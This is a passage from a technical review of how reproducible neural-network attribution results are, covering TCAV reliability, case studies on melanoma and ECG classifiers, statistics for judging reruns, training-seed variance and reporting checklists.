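Consistency across layers is 0.5 if three of four layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for a selection of 16 concepts and 6 classes on ImageNet. Complete disagreement was rare (5.5% and 2.1% of cases), but 23% of cases on Elements and 14% on ImageNet had a consistency of 0.5 or less. A rerun that uses another layer can therefore reverse a result even if neither team made an error. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that each layer represents a different aspect of the concept and recommend computing scores for several layers.

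CAVs can also mix related concepts. Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on images in which colour and shape were unrelated, and another on images in which only triangles were red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were more alike in the second network than in the first, and "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. They thought it unlikely that the second network used colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. But perfect accuracy shows only that the network doesn't need red. Red is still a clue to triangles in this dataset and could raise the class score. Either way, a high TCAV score can't separate the influence of two concepts whose CAVs overlap.

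Concept scores also depend on where the concept appears in the example images. When the concept images showed stripes only on the left, the CAV represented stripes on the left. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, CAVs for left-hand stripes had high scores, while those for right-hand stripes often did no better than random CAVs. A second team that crops its concept images differently may therefore get a different score. Nicolson and colleagues recommend plotting which regions of the image contribute most to a CAV.

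Even the images without the concept affect what a CAV means. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognize melanoma, a skin cancer, and fitted CAVs for features that doctors look for, such as irregular streaks. With random skin images as the contrast, the classifiers that defined these CAVs were only 50–65% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. With images that experts had marked as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%. CAVs for irrelevant marks, such as a ruler in the picture, reached 80–90%. Readers therefore need to know which contrast images were used, because they are part of the concept's definition, and how accurate the classifier was, because low accuracy can show that the CAV is close to meaningless.

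### Two TCAV programs on melanoma classifiers

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested whether TCAV could identify a concept that a classifier had been trained to detect. They built 16 classifiers as controls, four for each of four skin features. To discourage the controls from learning something else, they paired training images that differed strongly in the target feature but little in six others. The feature labels came from another model, not from doctors.

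They compared four methods. The first two were their own TCAV code and the TCAV program in Captum, a widely used software library. The third, which they call a counterfactual audit, uses an image generator to strengthen one feature at a time and measures how the classifier's output changes. The fourth is a regression that predicts the classifier's output from feature scores on real images. The last column shows how well each method's results agreed between classifiers with the same architecture but different training seeds, as an average rank correlation.

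| Method | Controls whose target it found | Agreement between training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual audit | 16 of 16 | 0.883 |
| Regression on feature scores | 16 of 16 | 0.976 |
| TCAV, the team's code | 11 of 16 | 0.318 |
| TCAV, Captum | 0 of 3 | 0.209 |

The team's TCAV code failed on all four vision transformer controls and on one ResNet-50. When the team later reran the code on rebuilt data, it returned identical scores in all 12,480 cases. A rerun can therefore reproduce every score even though the method often misses what the classifier learned to detect.

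Results from the two TCAV programs also disagreed, with an average rank correlation of only 0.41. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the software, because the settings also differed. Captum analysed only the last of the team's two chosen layers, kept the activations from every image position separate, and paired each concept set with 10 random sets. The team's own code analysed both layers, averaged the activations over positions and drew new concept and random images for each of 20 fits.

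The layer explains a striking feature of the results: 95.8% of Captum's scores were exactly 0 or 1. In a ResNet-50, the last layer feeds into a simple average and then a linear formula. The gradient of the class score is therefore the same vector, *w*, for every image, and the derivative along the CAV is

$$S(x) = w \cdot v$$

for every image *x*. Either all the images count as positive or none do. The team's own code gave only zeros and ones at this layer too. If 13 of 20 fits give 1 and seven give 0, the average is 0.65, but this number no longer describes a share of images. It shows how often the random draw produced a CAV on one side of a boundary.

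Rahman and colleagues also found a bug in Captum 0.9.0, which reported an accuracy of about 0.5 for its CAV classifiers even in a toy example with two perfectly separable sets. The bug doesn't affect the CAVs or the TCAV scores, and the current code handles the case correctly. But a team that used the reported accuracy to screen concepts could have discarded good ones.

The pass rates in the table overstate how precisely the experiment ranks the methods. Captum was tested against only three controls, and the four controls for each feature shared their training images, so they were not independent tests. The methods also had different criteria for passing. The test was easy for the regression because the paired images removed most of the correlation between features, which is the main source of error for this kind of method on ordinary data.

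The counterfactual audit had also failed the team's first test. A classifier meant to detect a blue-white veil had learned from images that differed much more in blood vessels than in the veil, so the audit picked up the blood vessels. The team's TCAV code passed, but only because its concept images came from the same flawed labels. Rahman and colleagues designed the paired controls after seeing this failure, although they fixed the rules for passing before running the new tests.

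### Five retrained heart-rhythm models

The low agreement between training runs in the melanoma study is a problem for any claim about what a type of model learns. Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, studied this problem in a small network that detects atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. The team cut 84 electrical recordings of the heart, each about a day long, into 10-second windows. The first network had an AUC of 0.976 on patients held out of training.

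The team tested three concepts: irregular timing between beats, abnormal beats, and distance from a change of rhythm. They fitted 200 CAVs for each concept at each of three layers, using new samples of up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without it. They then compared the TCAV scores with those of 200 random CAVs.

Because all three concepts are related to fibrillation, a CAV might simply separate windows with fibrillation from windows without it. Jennah and colleagues therefore refitted the CAVs using only windows without fibrillation. Six of the nine results kept their direction and significance. One reversed direction, one lost significance and one gained it.

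They then trained four more networks with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the training data, and repeated the controlled analysis. In the table, a plus means the concept significantly raised the network's score for fibrillation, a minus means the concept significantly lowered it, and "n.s." means the result was not significant.

| Concept | Layer | First network | Four retrained networks | Published verdict |
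|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | +, +, +, + | Replicates |
| Irregular timing | Middle | − | −, +, +, n.s. | Reversal |
| Irregular timing | Final | + | n.s., +, n.s., + | Inconclusive |
| Abnormal beats | Early | + | +, +, +, + | Replicates |
| Abnormal beats | Middle | − | −, +, +, + | Reversal |
| Abnormal beats | Final | + | n.s., +, +, + | Inconclusive |
| Distance from rhythm change | Early | + | −, −, −, + | Reversal |
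| Distance from rhythm change | Middle | n.s. | −, −, −, − | Replicates |
| Distance from rhythm change | Final | − | n.s., −, +, + | Reversal |

Jennah and colleagues report three replications, four reversals and two inconclusive results. But their rule counts a result as a replication only if it is significant in all five networks. Distance from a rhythm change at the middle layer was not significant in the first network, so the correct count is two replications, four reversals and three inconclusive results.

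The rule is stricter about replications than about reversals, since one network with a significant opposite result is enough for a reversal. All four reversals would still count if the rule required two such networks, because at least two retrained networks contradicted the first in every case. Requiring three would leave two reversals, although the paper implies only one would remain.

The final layer's result for distance from a rhythm change shows why it is risky to rely on one network. The result was significant in the first network (p < 0.001), with or without the control for fibrillation, but two retrained networks gave significant results in the opposite direction. The 200 fits could not have revealed this because they all used the same network.

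It is less clear whether the reversals reflect real differences between the networks. The networks may have learned different rules, in which case every score could be right. But irregular timing is a defining sign of fibrillation, so it would be odd if it made some of the networks less likely to predict fibrillation. In windows without fibrillation, irregular timing may come mostly from abnormal beats, and the CAV may then represent those beats instead.

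The comparison between networks also records only the direction and significance of each result. With 200 fits, even a small departure from the random CAVs can be significant, so a reversal could mean a change from 0.9 to 0.1 or from 0.53 to 0.47. Five networks are also too few to establish how often a result would replicate. If the direction in each network were decided by a coin toss, all five would still agree one time in 16.

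## Why a smaller rerun can disagree with a correct original

Teams that rerun an experiment usually have less time and computing power than the original researchers, so they may use fewer test images, training runs or volunteers, or train on less data. Most of these reductions only make the result less certain, but training on less data also changes what the experiment measures, so the two results can differ even if both are correct.

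### Five sample sizes

"Sample size" can mean five different things in an attribution experiment.

| Sample | Example | Effect of a smaller sample |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | Photographs used to compute insertion scores | More noise |
| Training runs | Networks trained from different random seeds | More noise |
| Participants | People who predict a classifier's output | More noise |
| Concept examples | Images used to fit a CAV | More noise, sometimes a shifted average |
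| Training data | Images from which the network learns | A different network |

The first three rows assume that the smaller sample is drawn at random from the same population. Colliot and colleagues treat a rerun on such a sample as statistically equivalent to the original, though they admit that the boundaries between populations are hard to define exactly. A team that keeps only photographs of a certain kind is testing the method on a different population. In the rerun of "Why Not Other Classes?", for example, the contrastive maps lost their advantage on images where the network gave no second class a high probability.

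Concept examples are a mixed case. As with random images, using fewer can shift the average TCAV score as well as adding noise.

Training data is different because the network is the object under study. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, define the expected error of a training procedure *P* as

$$R_P(D, n) = \mathbb{E}_{S \sim D^n}\big[R(h_S, D)\big]$$

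Here *S* is a training set of *n* examples drawn from the population *D*, *h*_S is the network trained on *S*, and *R* on the right is that network's error on the whole population. The definition depends on *n*, so a rerun with a different *n* estimates a different quantity. The same is true if *R* is an insertion score instead of an error.

Suppose a training method improves saliency maps by 2.0 points when the network learns from a full dataset, but by only 0.5 points when it learns from a fifth of it. A second team that trains 50 networks on a fifth of the data might get a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 0.7. This excludes the published 2.0, yet both results are correct. The interval measures only the uncertainty about the improvement on a fifth of the data, so it can't show whether the published result for the full dataset is right.

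The LICO rerun on 20% of ImageNet has this limitation. A team that can't train on the full dataset could train on 10%, 20% and 40% of it to see whether the gain depends on the amount of data, but a conclusion about the full dataset would still be an extrapolation.

### The prediction interval

When a rerun differs from the original only in its amount of noise, we can calculate how far apart the two results should be. Suppose an original paper compares two attribution methods on one trained network. On 2,000 photographs, the first method's insertion score averages 2.0 points higher than the second's (on a scale of 0 to 100), and the difference has a standard deviation of 20 points across photographs. A second team repeats the comparison on the same network with 200 new photographs of the same kind.

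The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of photographs:

$$SE_{\text{original}} = \frac{20}{\sqrt{2000}} = 0.447, \qquad SE_{\text{rerun}} = \frac{20}{\sqrt{200}} = 1.414$$

Both estimates contain error, so the variance of the difference between them is the sum of their variances. The 95% prediction interval for the rerun is

$$2.0 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.447^2 + 1.414^2} = 2.0 \pm 2.9$$

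or −0.9 to 4.9. If both experiments estimate the same gain, the second team's result should fall in this range about 95% of the time. It could therefore find no gain, or even a small loss, without contradicting the original.

If the second team had picked its 200 photographs from the original 2,000, the two results would share some of their error. The variance of the difference would then be 400 × (1/200 − 1/2000) = 1.8, and the interval would narrow to −0.6 to 4.6.

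The calculation depends on comparing the methods photograph by photograph. Some photographs score high with any method, and taking differences removes this shared variation. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 25 and the correlation between them is 0.68, the differences have a standard deviation of 20. Treating the two sets of scores as independent would give about 35. Simulations in *Classifier comparison using precision* (Gondara, 2016) showed that a test for independent samples had less power than one that accounted for such correlation.

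A rerun result inside the prediction interval is weak support for the original. If a bug had produced the published gain and the true gain were zero, about 74% of reruns with 200 photographs would still fall inside the interval, between −0.9 and 4.9.

### Power and the wrong sign

Many teams instead ask whether the rerun finds a significant gain of its own. With 200 photographs, an estimate is significant at the usual 5% level only if it is at least 1.96 × 1.414 = 2.77 points from zero. If the true gain is 2.0, the probability of reaching that level is

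$$P(\text{estimate} > 2.77) = P\!\left(Z > \frac{2.77 - 2.0}{1.414}\right) \approx 0.29$$

where *Z* follows the standard bell curve. The rerun's power is therefore about 29%, and roughly seven in ten such reruns would miss a real gain. About 8% would even find that the first method does worse, since a true gain of 2.0 is only 1.41 standard errors above zero. A team that ignored the pairing would have a power of only about 13%. For 80% power, the second team would need about 785 photographs.

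The same calculation applies to studies with people, such as the one by Alqaraawi and colleagues, which had 32 people per group and a standard deviation of about 11 points. If its 5.6-point gain from saliency maps is exactly right, a repeat with the same number of people has just over a 50% chance of a significant result. The prediction interval for the repeat runs from −2 to 13 points. A new study would need about 60 people per group for 80% power, or about 240 per group if the true gain is half as large.

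### Significant there, not here

A significant result and a non-significant one do not necessarily conflict, although people often conclude that they do. Suppose the second team finds a gain of 1.5 points. This is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.29), whereas the original gain of 2.0 is (p < 0.0001). But the two estimates differ by only 0.5, with a standard error of 1.48, so there is no evidence of a conflict (p = 0.74).

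The table applies both tests to five possible results from 200 photographs.

| Rerun's estimate | p-value against zero | p-value against the original | Inside the prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.0004 | 0.04 | No |
| 3.0 | 0.03 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.74 | Yes |
| −0.5 | 0.72 | 0.09 | Yes |
| −1.5 | 0.29 | 0.02 | No |

Estimates of 1.5 and −1.5 have the same p-value against zero, but only the second conflicts with the original. An estimate of 5.0 confirms that there is a gain but suggests that its size differs between the experiments.

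The last two columns always agree because they are the same test in two forms. *Replication Studies*, a textbook chapter by Lakens, makes this point about prediction intervals and calls the test of a difference the most intuitive and coherent way to claim that a study failed to replicate. However, the test is weak when the original study is small. In the chapter's example, an original study with 30 people in each of two groups finds a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. A rerun with 100 people per group finds no difference, but the two results are only just significantly different (p = 0.048).

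One way to combine the tests is to count a result as replicated only if it differs significantly from zero but not from the original. A result counts as a failure if it differs significantly from the original but not from zero. *Replication Studies* describes this rule but warns that it would leave most comparisons undecided, as it does here for 1.5 and −0.5.

### Why small originals exaggerate

Sometimes the original is the small experiment. Suppose the first team had used 200 photographs and published only if the gain was significant. Every published estimate would then be at least 2.77, although the true gain is 2.0, and the average would be about 3.7, nearly twice the true gain. With 2,000 photographs, almost every estimate would be significant, and the exaggeration would disappear.

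*The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size* (Simonsohn, 2013) gives a more extreme case from psychology. If the true difference between two groups of 20 people is 0.2 standard deviations, published studies will report an average difference of 0.78.

A second team that trusts an exaggerated estimate will plan too small a rerun. To have 80% power to detect a gain of 3.7 points, it would need about 230 photographs. If the true gain is 2.0 points, 230 photographs give only about 33% power. Simonsohn calculated that if original studies have 50% power, reruns designed for 80% power using published effects actually have 51%.

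A large psychology project had a similar shortfall. According to *Replication Studies*, the project repeated 97 studies that had reported significant results, with an estimated 92% power to detect the published effects. If the effects were as large as reported, about 89 of the repeats should have been significant, but only 35 were. Exaggerated effect sizes can explain part of the gap, and false positives and differences between the experiments may explain the rest.

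Vu (2023) argues that the usual way of choosing a rerun's sample size would make replication rates fall short of their target even without such problems. Suppose the true gain is 2.0, and half of the original teams estimate it as 1.0 and the other half as 3.0, so that their estimates are right on average. Reruns planned for 80% power would use about 3,140 photographs in the first case and 349 in the second. Their real power would be almost 100% and 46%, an average of 73%. The average falls below 80% because power can't exceed 100%, so the underestimates can't raise it as much as the overestimates lower it.

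### Small telescopes

Suppose the second team's 200 photographs give a result of −0.5. The sign is wrong and the result is not significant, so the team might report a failure to replicate. Simonsohn's method in *Small telescopes* (2015) distinguishes reruns that show a negligible effect from those that are too noisy. It tests whether the rerun rules out an effect large enough for the original study to have detected.

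By convention, the method takes the effect that the original had a 33% chance of detecting. For the original with 2,000 photographs, this is

$$d_{33} = (1.96 - 0.44) \times 0.447 = 0.68$$

where 0.44 is the point that a standard bell curve exceeds 33% of the time. The rerun counts as evidence against a detectable effect if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely below 0.68. Here the interval is

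$$-0.5 \pm 1.645 \times 1.414 = -2.8 \text{ to } 1.8$$

so the rerun is uninformative. It can't rule out a gain of 0.68, or even one of 1.8. The team was unlikely to reach a firmer conclusion with so few photographs. If the true gain were zero, only about 12% of reruns of this size would rule out 0.68.

Simonsohn recommends a rerun 2.5 times as large as the original, which would mean 5,000 photographs here. If the true effect is zero and the rerun is *k* times the original's size, its chance of ruling out *d*₃₃ is approximately

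$$\Phi(1.52\sqrt{k} - 1.645)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. This gives 45% for a rerun of the same size and 78% for one 2.5 times as large, close to the 80% that Simonsohn states. The rule doesn't depend on the published effect, so exaggeration can't mislead it. For the saliency-map study with 32 people per group, it would mean 80 per group.

The method has two weaknesses. *Replication Studies* calls the choice of 33% "completely arbitrary", and points out that small originals are the easiest to reject because they could detect only large effects. If the original had used 200 photographs, *d*₃₃ would be 2.15. A rerun with 5,000 photographs and a result of 1.5 would have a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.0. This interval rules out 2.15, even though it shows that the gain is real. A later version of the method, *Performing Small-Telescopes Analysis by Resampling*,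 therefore tests both whether the rerun's effect is significant and whether the original could have detected it. If only one is true, the outcome may count as mixed.

A better threshold, where researchers can agree on one, is the smallest gain that matters in practice. If differences below 1 point are unimportant, a team can try to show that the gain lies between −1 and 1, which requires the whole 90% interval to fit inside that range. If the true gain is zero, the team would need about 3,430 photographs to have an 80% chance of showing this, so a nonsignificant result from 200 photographs does not establish that two methods are equally good.

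### Variation between training runs

So far, both teams have studied the same trained network. But many papers make claims about a type of network or a way of training it, and then the second team has to train its own. Suppose the gain varies between trained networks with a standard deviation of *t* = 1.5 points. This is plausible, since insertion-minus-deletion scores had standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.9 points between training runs in Szewczyk and colleagues' rerun of LICO.

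If a team trains *m* networks and tests them all on the same *n* photographs, the variance of its average gain is roughly

$$\frac{t^2}{m} + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

with *s* = 20 for the variation between photographs.

| Training runs | Photographs | Variance from runs | Variance from photographs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2.25 | 0.20 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 2.25 | 0.01 | 1.50 |
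| 5 | 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.45 | 2.00 | 1.57 |

Testing a single network on 25 times as many photographs barely reduces the standard error, while training four more networks nearly halves it. A rerun with five networks and 200 photographs is as precise as an original with one network and 2,000 photographs.

The original result's 95% interval, calculated from the photographs alone, is 1.1 to 2.9, which is correct for that one network. If the result is used to estimate the average gain over all networks trained this way, its standard error is 1.57 and the interval should be −1.1 to 5.1. The narrower interval would contain the average gain only about 42% of the time. If each team trains one network, the prediction interval for the rerun is −3.1 to 7.1 instead of −0.9 to 4.9.

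Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, found the same problem in simulations. When the variation between runs was large, 95% intervals based only on test items contained the true difference between two methods about 53% of the time. Averaging more runs did not help, because the intervals narrowed as the error shrank.

The formula is approximate because some photographs favour the first method only in certain networks. That part of the variation shrinks when a team adds either photographs or runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of trained agents that solve mazes and similar tasks, separates all these sources. It assigns one variance to the training seed, one to the test map, one to the combination of seed and map, and one to repeated attempts by the same agent on the same map. In such a model, the average over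 *a* seeds, *b* maps and *c* attempts has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{a} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{map}}}{b} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed×map}}}{ab} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{attempt}}}{abc}$$

Only more seeds reduce the first term. Repeating the attribution method on one network is like adding attempts, so it can't replace retraining. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) makes the same argument about methods for removing information from a trained model. Some researchers had run those methods up to ten times from a single starting network.

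Even papers that train several networks may explain only one. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a study of leukaemia detection, averages the accuracy of its deep networks over three seeds but takes its Grad-CAM maps from the run with seed 42. It therefore shows how much accuracy varies between seeds, but not how much the maps vary.

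### How large the variation is

Most evidence on training runs concerns accuracy, not attribution. Bouthillier and colleagues studied five tasks in image recognition, language and biology, varying one source of randomness at a time with 200 seeds for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance. A network's starting weights usually caused less than half as much. The order of the training examples and the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) each had about the same effect as the starting weights.

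The combined variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore simulated researchers who train each method once and declare a winner if the margin matches a typical published improvement. These researchers declared a winner in about 10% of cases when neither method was better. They missed about 75% of real improvements, defined as those where the better method would win at least three comparisons out of four.

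Knopov and Shvai measured the effect of the seed alone using two public collections of trained networks, one of 1,000 small image classifiers and one of 25 versions of the language model BERT. The last column gives the number of runs per method needed for an 80% chance of showing that two equally accurate methods differ by less than 1 point.

| Network and task | Test items | Standard deviation between runs, in points | Runs needed per method |
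|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 1.36 | 33 |
| BERT, whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 277 | 6.09 | 636 |
| BERT, sentiment of a sentence (SST-2) | 872 | 0.49 | 5 |
| BERT, how two sentences are related (MNLI) | 9,815 | 0.21 | 5 |

(For the last task, the formula gives 3, but Knopov and Shvai don't trust it below 5.) The spread on RTE is almost 30 times the spread on MNLI, although the 25 networks came from the same recipe. A team therefore can't reuse a value of *t* from another task.

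The results also do not always follow a bell curve. The worst of the 1,000 image classifiers was 8 points below the median, and a team that trains two or three networks will rarely see one that bad.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a team that had compared training recipes for a language model as if a second run would give the same score. When the team changed only the seed, the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, accepts a single run for measurements such as speed but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy.

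These figures may not apply to saliency scores, which could vary more or less than accuracy does, as Arun and colleagues showed with the X-ray networks they trained.

### What the runs have in common

Training runs can also share errors. If a team tunes the hyperparameters once and then changes only the starting weights, all its networks inherit whatever was lucky or unlucky about that tuning. Bouthillier and colleagues show that the variance of an average over *k* such runs is

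$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

where *V* is the variance of one run and ρ is the correlation between runs. If ρ = 0.5, five runs are worth only 1.7 independent ones, and no number of runs is worth more than two. In their experiments, varying only the starting weights was worth at most about two fully independent runs, whereas varying everything except the hyperparameters was worth between 2 and 100, depending on the task. The extra variation cost nothing, because the number of training runs stayed the same.

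This is a reason to vary as much of the setup as possible when the claim is about a method in general. If the claim is about one published setting, the hyperparameters of that setting are part of what is being measured, so a rerun should keep them.

Similarly, two teams can use the same test photographs. If the claim concerns only those photographs, the term *s*²/*n* disappears, and Knopov and Shvai show that a team then needs to know only the spread between runs. On the sentiment task, all 25 BERT networks classified 82% of the sentences correctly, so their scores varied much less than the small test set would suggest. Adding the usual sampling error for the sentences would have raised the number of runs needed from 5 to 20. But a shared set of photographs can favour one method by chance, and retraining the networks will not reveal this.

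### Choosing the numbers of runs and photographs

The team needs a standard error of about 0.71, or a variance of 0.51, to have 80% power to detect a gain of 2.0 on photographs in general. With 2,000 photographs, that would take eight training runs. No number of runs would be enough with 200 photographs, because the photographs alone contribute a variance of 2.0. A single run would not be enough with any number of photographs, because the run alone contributes 2.25.

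*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends using a small pilot of perhaps ten seeds to estimate the spread between runs before choosing the final number of seeds. It also warns that adding runs doesn't help when each run contains too few of the rare events being studied, such as a computer system's slowest responses.

A very small pilot can easily mislead. In one of Knopov and Shvai's examples, with two runs per method, the best estimate was that 12 runs per method were needed, but the data were compatible with anything from 4 to several thousand. They also tested pilots of five runs per method on the 1,000 image classifiers, with a target of 80% power. Two-thirds of the pilots underestimated the number of runs needed, and the final experiments reached only 60% to 66% power. Planning with a cautiously high estimate of the spread raised power to between 78% and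 80%, but required about 50% more runs.

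## Standards for comparing a rerun with the original

A rerun can differ from the original because one of them contains an error, because they estimate different quantities, or because at least one is imprecise. To tell these causes apart, both teams have to report more than a score and a few pictures. The team doing the rerun also has to decide beforehand what it will count as agreement.

### What a comparison needs

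A comparison between two attribution experiments needs eight things.

1. A claim stated as a target quantity. "The new training method improves saliency maps" becomes testable only with a named score, dataset and type of network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical practice in the field, lists four basic ways in which interpretability results fail. One is a mismatch between the claim and the measured quantity. For example, a researcher may show that a simple classifier can read a concept from a network's activations, and then report that the network computes the concept.

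2. A list of what the rerun kept and changed. A label such as "reproduction" is not enough. Desai and colleagues describe a team that found the original code and data incomplete or incorrect, wrote new code and obtained the original results. The rerun still didn't meet a published definition of reproducibility.

3. All sample sizes, including the number of training runs. Desai and colleagues cite 16 training runs of LeNet5, a small image network, with identical hyperparameters. Accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%, so a reader who doesn't know how many networks a team trained can't judge its result.

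4. The uncertainty of both results. Without the original's uncertainty, the second team can't calculate a prediction interval. It can assume that the original varied as much as its own runs do, but it should state that assumption.

5. A rule for agreement, fixed beforehand. In the reruns of *Label-Free Explainability*, two teams obtained similarly mismatched curves on CIFAR-10. One called the claim partially reproducible and the other called it confirmed. Stating their rules in advance would at least have shown why.

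6. A positive control, meaning a case in which the effect certainly exists. If the rerun misses the effect there, a negative result elsewhere means little. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe one for text classifiers: plant a word that gives away the answer, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top.

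7. Released code, trained weights and raw attribution scores. A picture hides how the team scaled, clipped and coloured the scores, which is why Eriksson and colleagues could not explain their mismatched heatmaps. The raw scores for 2,000 maps of 224 by 224 pixels take up only about 400 megabytes.

8. Contact with the original authors. In the attempt to run the code of 601 systems papers, the authors' help raised the success rate from 48.3% to 54.0% when there was ample time. Authors can also correct the paper itself, as they did with the misprinted pixel limit in "Why Not Other Classes?". But their advice makes a rerun less independent, so the second team should record what they said and when.

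### Three verdicts

If teams can report only success or failure, readers will tend to count a rerun that was too small to find anything as evidence against the original. A third verdict, inconclusive, prevents this. The following rule is one way to assign the verdicts when the original claims a gain:

1. If the positive control fails or the rerun changed the target quantity, the verdict is inconclusive.
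2. Otherwise, the rerun disagrees if its estimate falls outside the prediction interval. It also disagrees if its 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the smallest gain that matters.
3. If neither condition holds, the rerun agrees if its confidence interval lies entirely above zero. If the interval includes zero, the verdict is inconclusive.

The comparison needs a smallest gain that matters because an imprecise original has a prediction interval so wide that almost any rerun would fall inside it, even a large and careful one that found no gain. A rerun estimate above the interval also counts as disagreement, but the report should make clear that the disagreement is about the size of the gain, not its direction.

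Each claim in a paper needs its own verdict. The rerun of post-hoc concept bottlenecks, for example, supported the claim about performance but was inconclusive about editing, because its models had little for editing to correct. The LICO experiment used only a fifth of ImageNet, which changed the quantity being measured, so it is inconclusive about the full dataset.

Teams may use "inconclusive" to avoid criticizing colleagues. Fixing the rule in advance makes that harder, and so does publishing the estimate and its interval with every verdict. Publishing these numbers also lets others combine inconclusive reruns. If three teams each test the same network on 200 different photographs and get a standard error of 1.4 points, the average of their estimates has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

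### An invented rerun from start to finish

Suppose a paper claims that a new attribution method, M, produces better saliency maps than Grad-CAM. The original team trained five networks on a bird dataset. M's insertion score exceeded Grad-CAM's by 4.9, 3.1, 4.4, 2.6 and 5.0 points on a scale of 0 to 100, an average of 4.0. The team released its training code and the code for M, but no evaluation code, weights or raw maps.

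The second team first writes down the target quantity, which is M's average gain in insertion score over Grad-CAM on the paper's 2,000 test photographs, across networks trained with the published settings. Because the claim is about these photographs only, the only variation that matters is between networks. The team keeps the training data, the settings, the photographs and the code for M. It changes the random seeds and writes its own evaluation code, which starts insertion from a plain grey canvas, as the paper describes.

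The team can afford five networks. The original gains have a standard deviation of 1.09. If the new networks vary equally, the prediction interval for their average gain is

$$4.0 \pm 2.78 \times 1.09 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}} = 4.0 \pm 1.9$$

or 2.1 to 5.9. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five networks give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The team also decides that gains below 1 point don't matter, and it sends the plan to the original authors before training anything.

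For the positive control, the team paints a red dot on every photograph of one species and trains a network that learns to rely on the dot. A map that marks only the dot should score far above a random map, and the evaluation code measures a gap of 31 points. This rules out gross errors in the code, but a gap that large is much easier to detect than one of 4 points.

The five new networks give an average gain of only 0.7, so by the rule, the rerun does not match the original. The team sends its scores to the original authors, who reply with their evaluation script. The script starts from a blurred copy of each photograph, not a grey canvas. The team can score the same five networks again without retraining them.

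| Canvas | Gains in the five new networks | Average | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey, as printed | 1.1, −0.3, 0.9, 0.2, 1.6 | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 | Disagrees |
| Blurred, as in the script | 3.4, 1.9, 3.6, 2.3, 4.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 to 4.3 | Agrees |

The team should publish both rows. The published number is reproducible under its original settings, but the printed description is wrong, and M's advantage seems to depend on the canvas. Publishing both also guards against abuse, since a team that keeps changing settings until the numbers match could confirm almost any result. Here the new setting came from the original script, not from a search for a better result.

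With only the first two networks, the result would be inconclusive even though both showed a gain on the blurred canvas. The average gain would be 2.65, but the 95% interval would run from −6.9 to 12.2.

### A checklist for attribution studies

Several proposals cover parts of this procedure. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item reporting checklist for methods that attribute shares of a single prediction to individual features. They present it as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

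| Part of the checklist | What a paper should report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the exact output explained; what counts as a feature and how scores become a picture; the baseline, or reference input |
| The method | What it means for a feature to be absent; the path or sampling scheme; the method's mathematical guarantees; the number of samples, the seeds and the uncertainty |
| The evidence | The result of a randomization test; a measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability; known weaknesses |

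The checklist would have prevented several of the disputes over saliency maps. Eriksson and colleagues would have known how Wang and Wang turned scores into colours. Readers of the first weight-randomization paper would have seen immediately that the comparison used absolute values and that Integrated Gradients started from a black image. Fletcher and colleagues would not have had to guess the depth and width of the LICO networks.

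The form would not have caught the misprinted pixel limit, because Wang and Wang did report a limit, just not the one they used. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification by Journals* (2026) similarly criticizes journal and conference policies because most consist of statements or checklists, which don't guarantee that an independent group has run the experiments.

The checklist's items on seeds and uncertainty cover only the sampling inside an attribution method, so a paper could complete all ten items after training one network. Sarpong and Commey list uncertainty from training as an open problem. They leave out TCAV, concept bottlenecks and circuits, which would need their own items, such as the source of the concept images.

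Even their example of a completed checklist omits details that a second team would need. It describes Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50 in detail, including the 30-pixel blur of the baseline and the 200 steps along the path. But it reports an insertion score of 0.74 without giving the number of images, the canvas used for insertion or a confidence interval.

A shorter proposal by Sarpong and Commey may be more useful for reruns. They recommend a series of checks for when two attribution methods give different results for the same prediction. The first is whether both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features. The researcher then compares the baselines and the definitions of an absent feature, and after that measures each method's sampling error against a run with many more samples. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after all these checks.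 A team whose map doesn't match the published one can use the same checks and also confirm that the networks are the same.

### Tests against random networks

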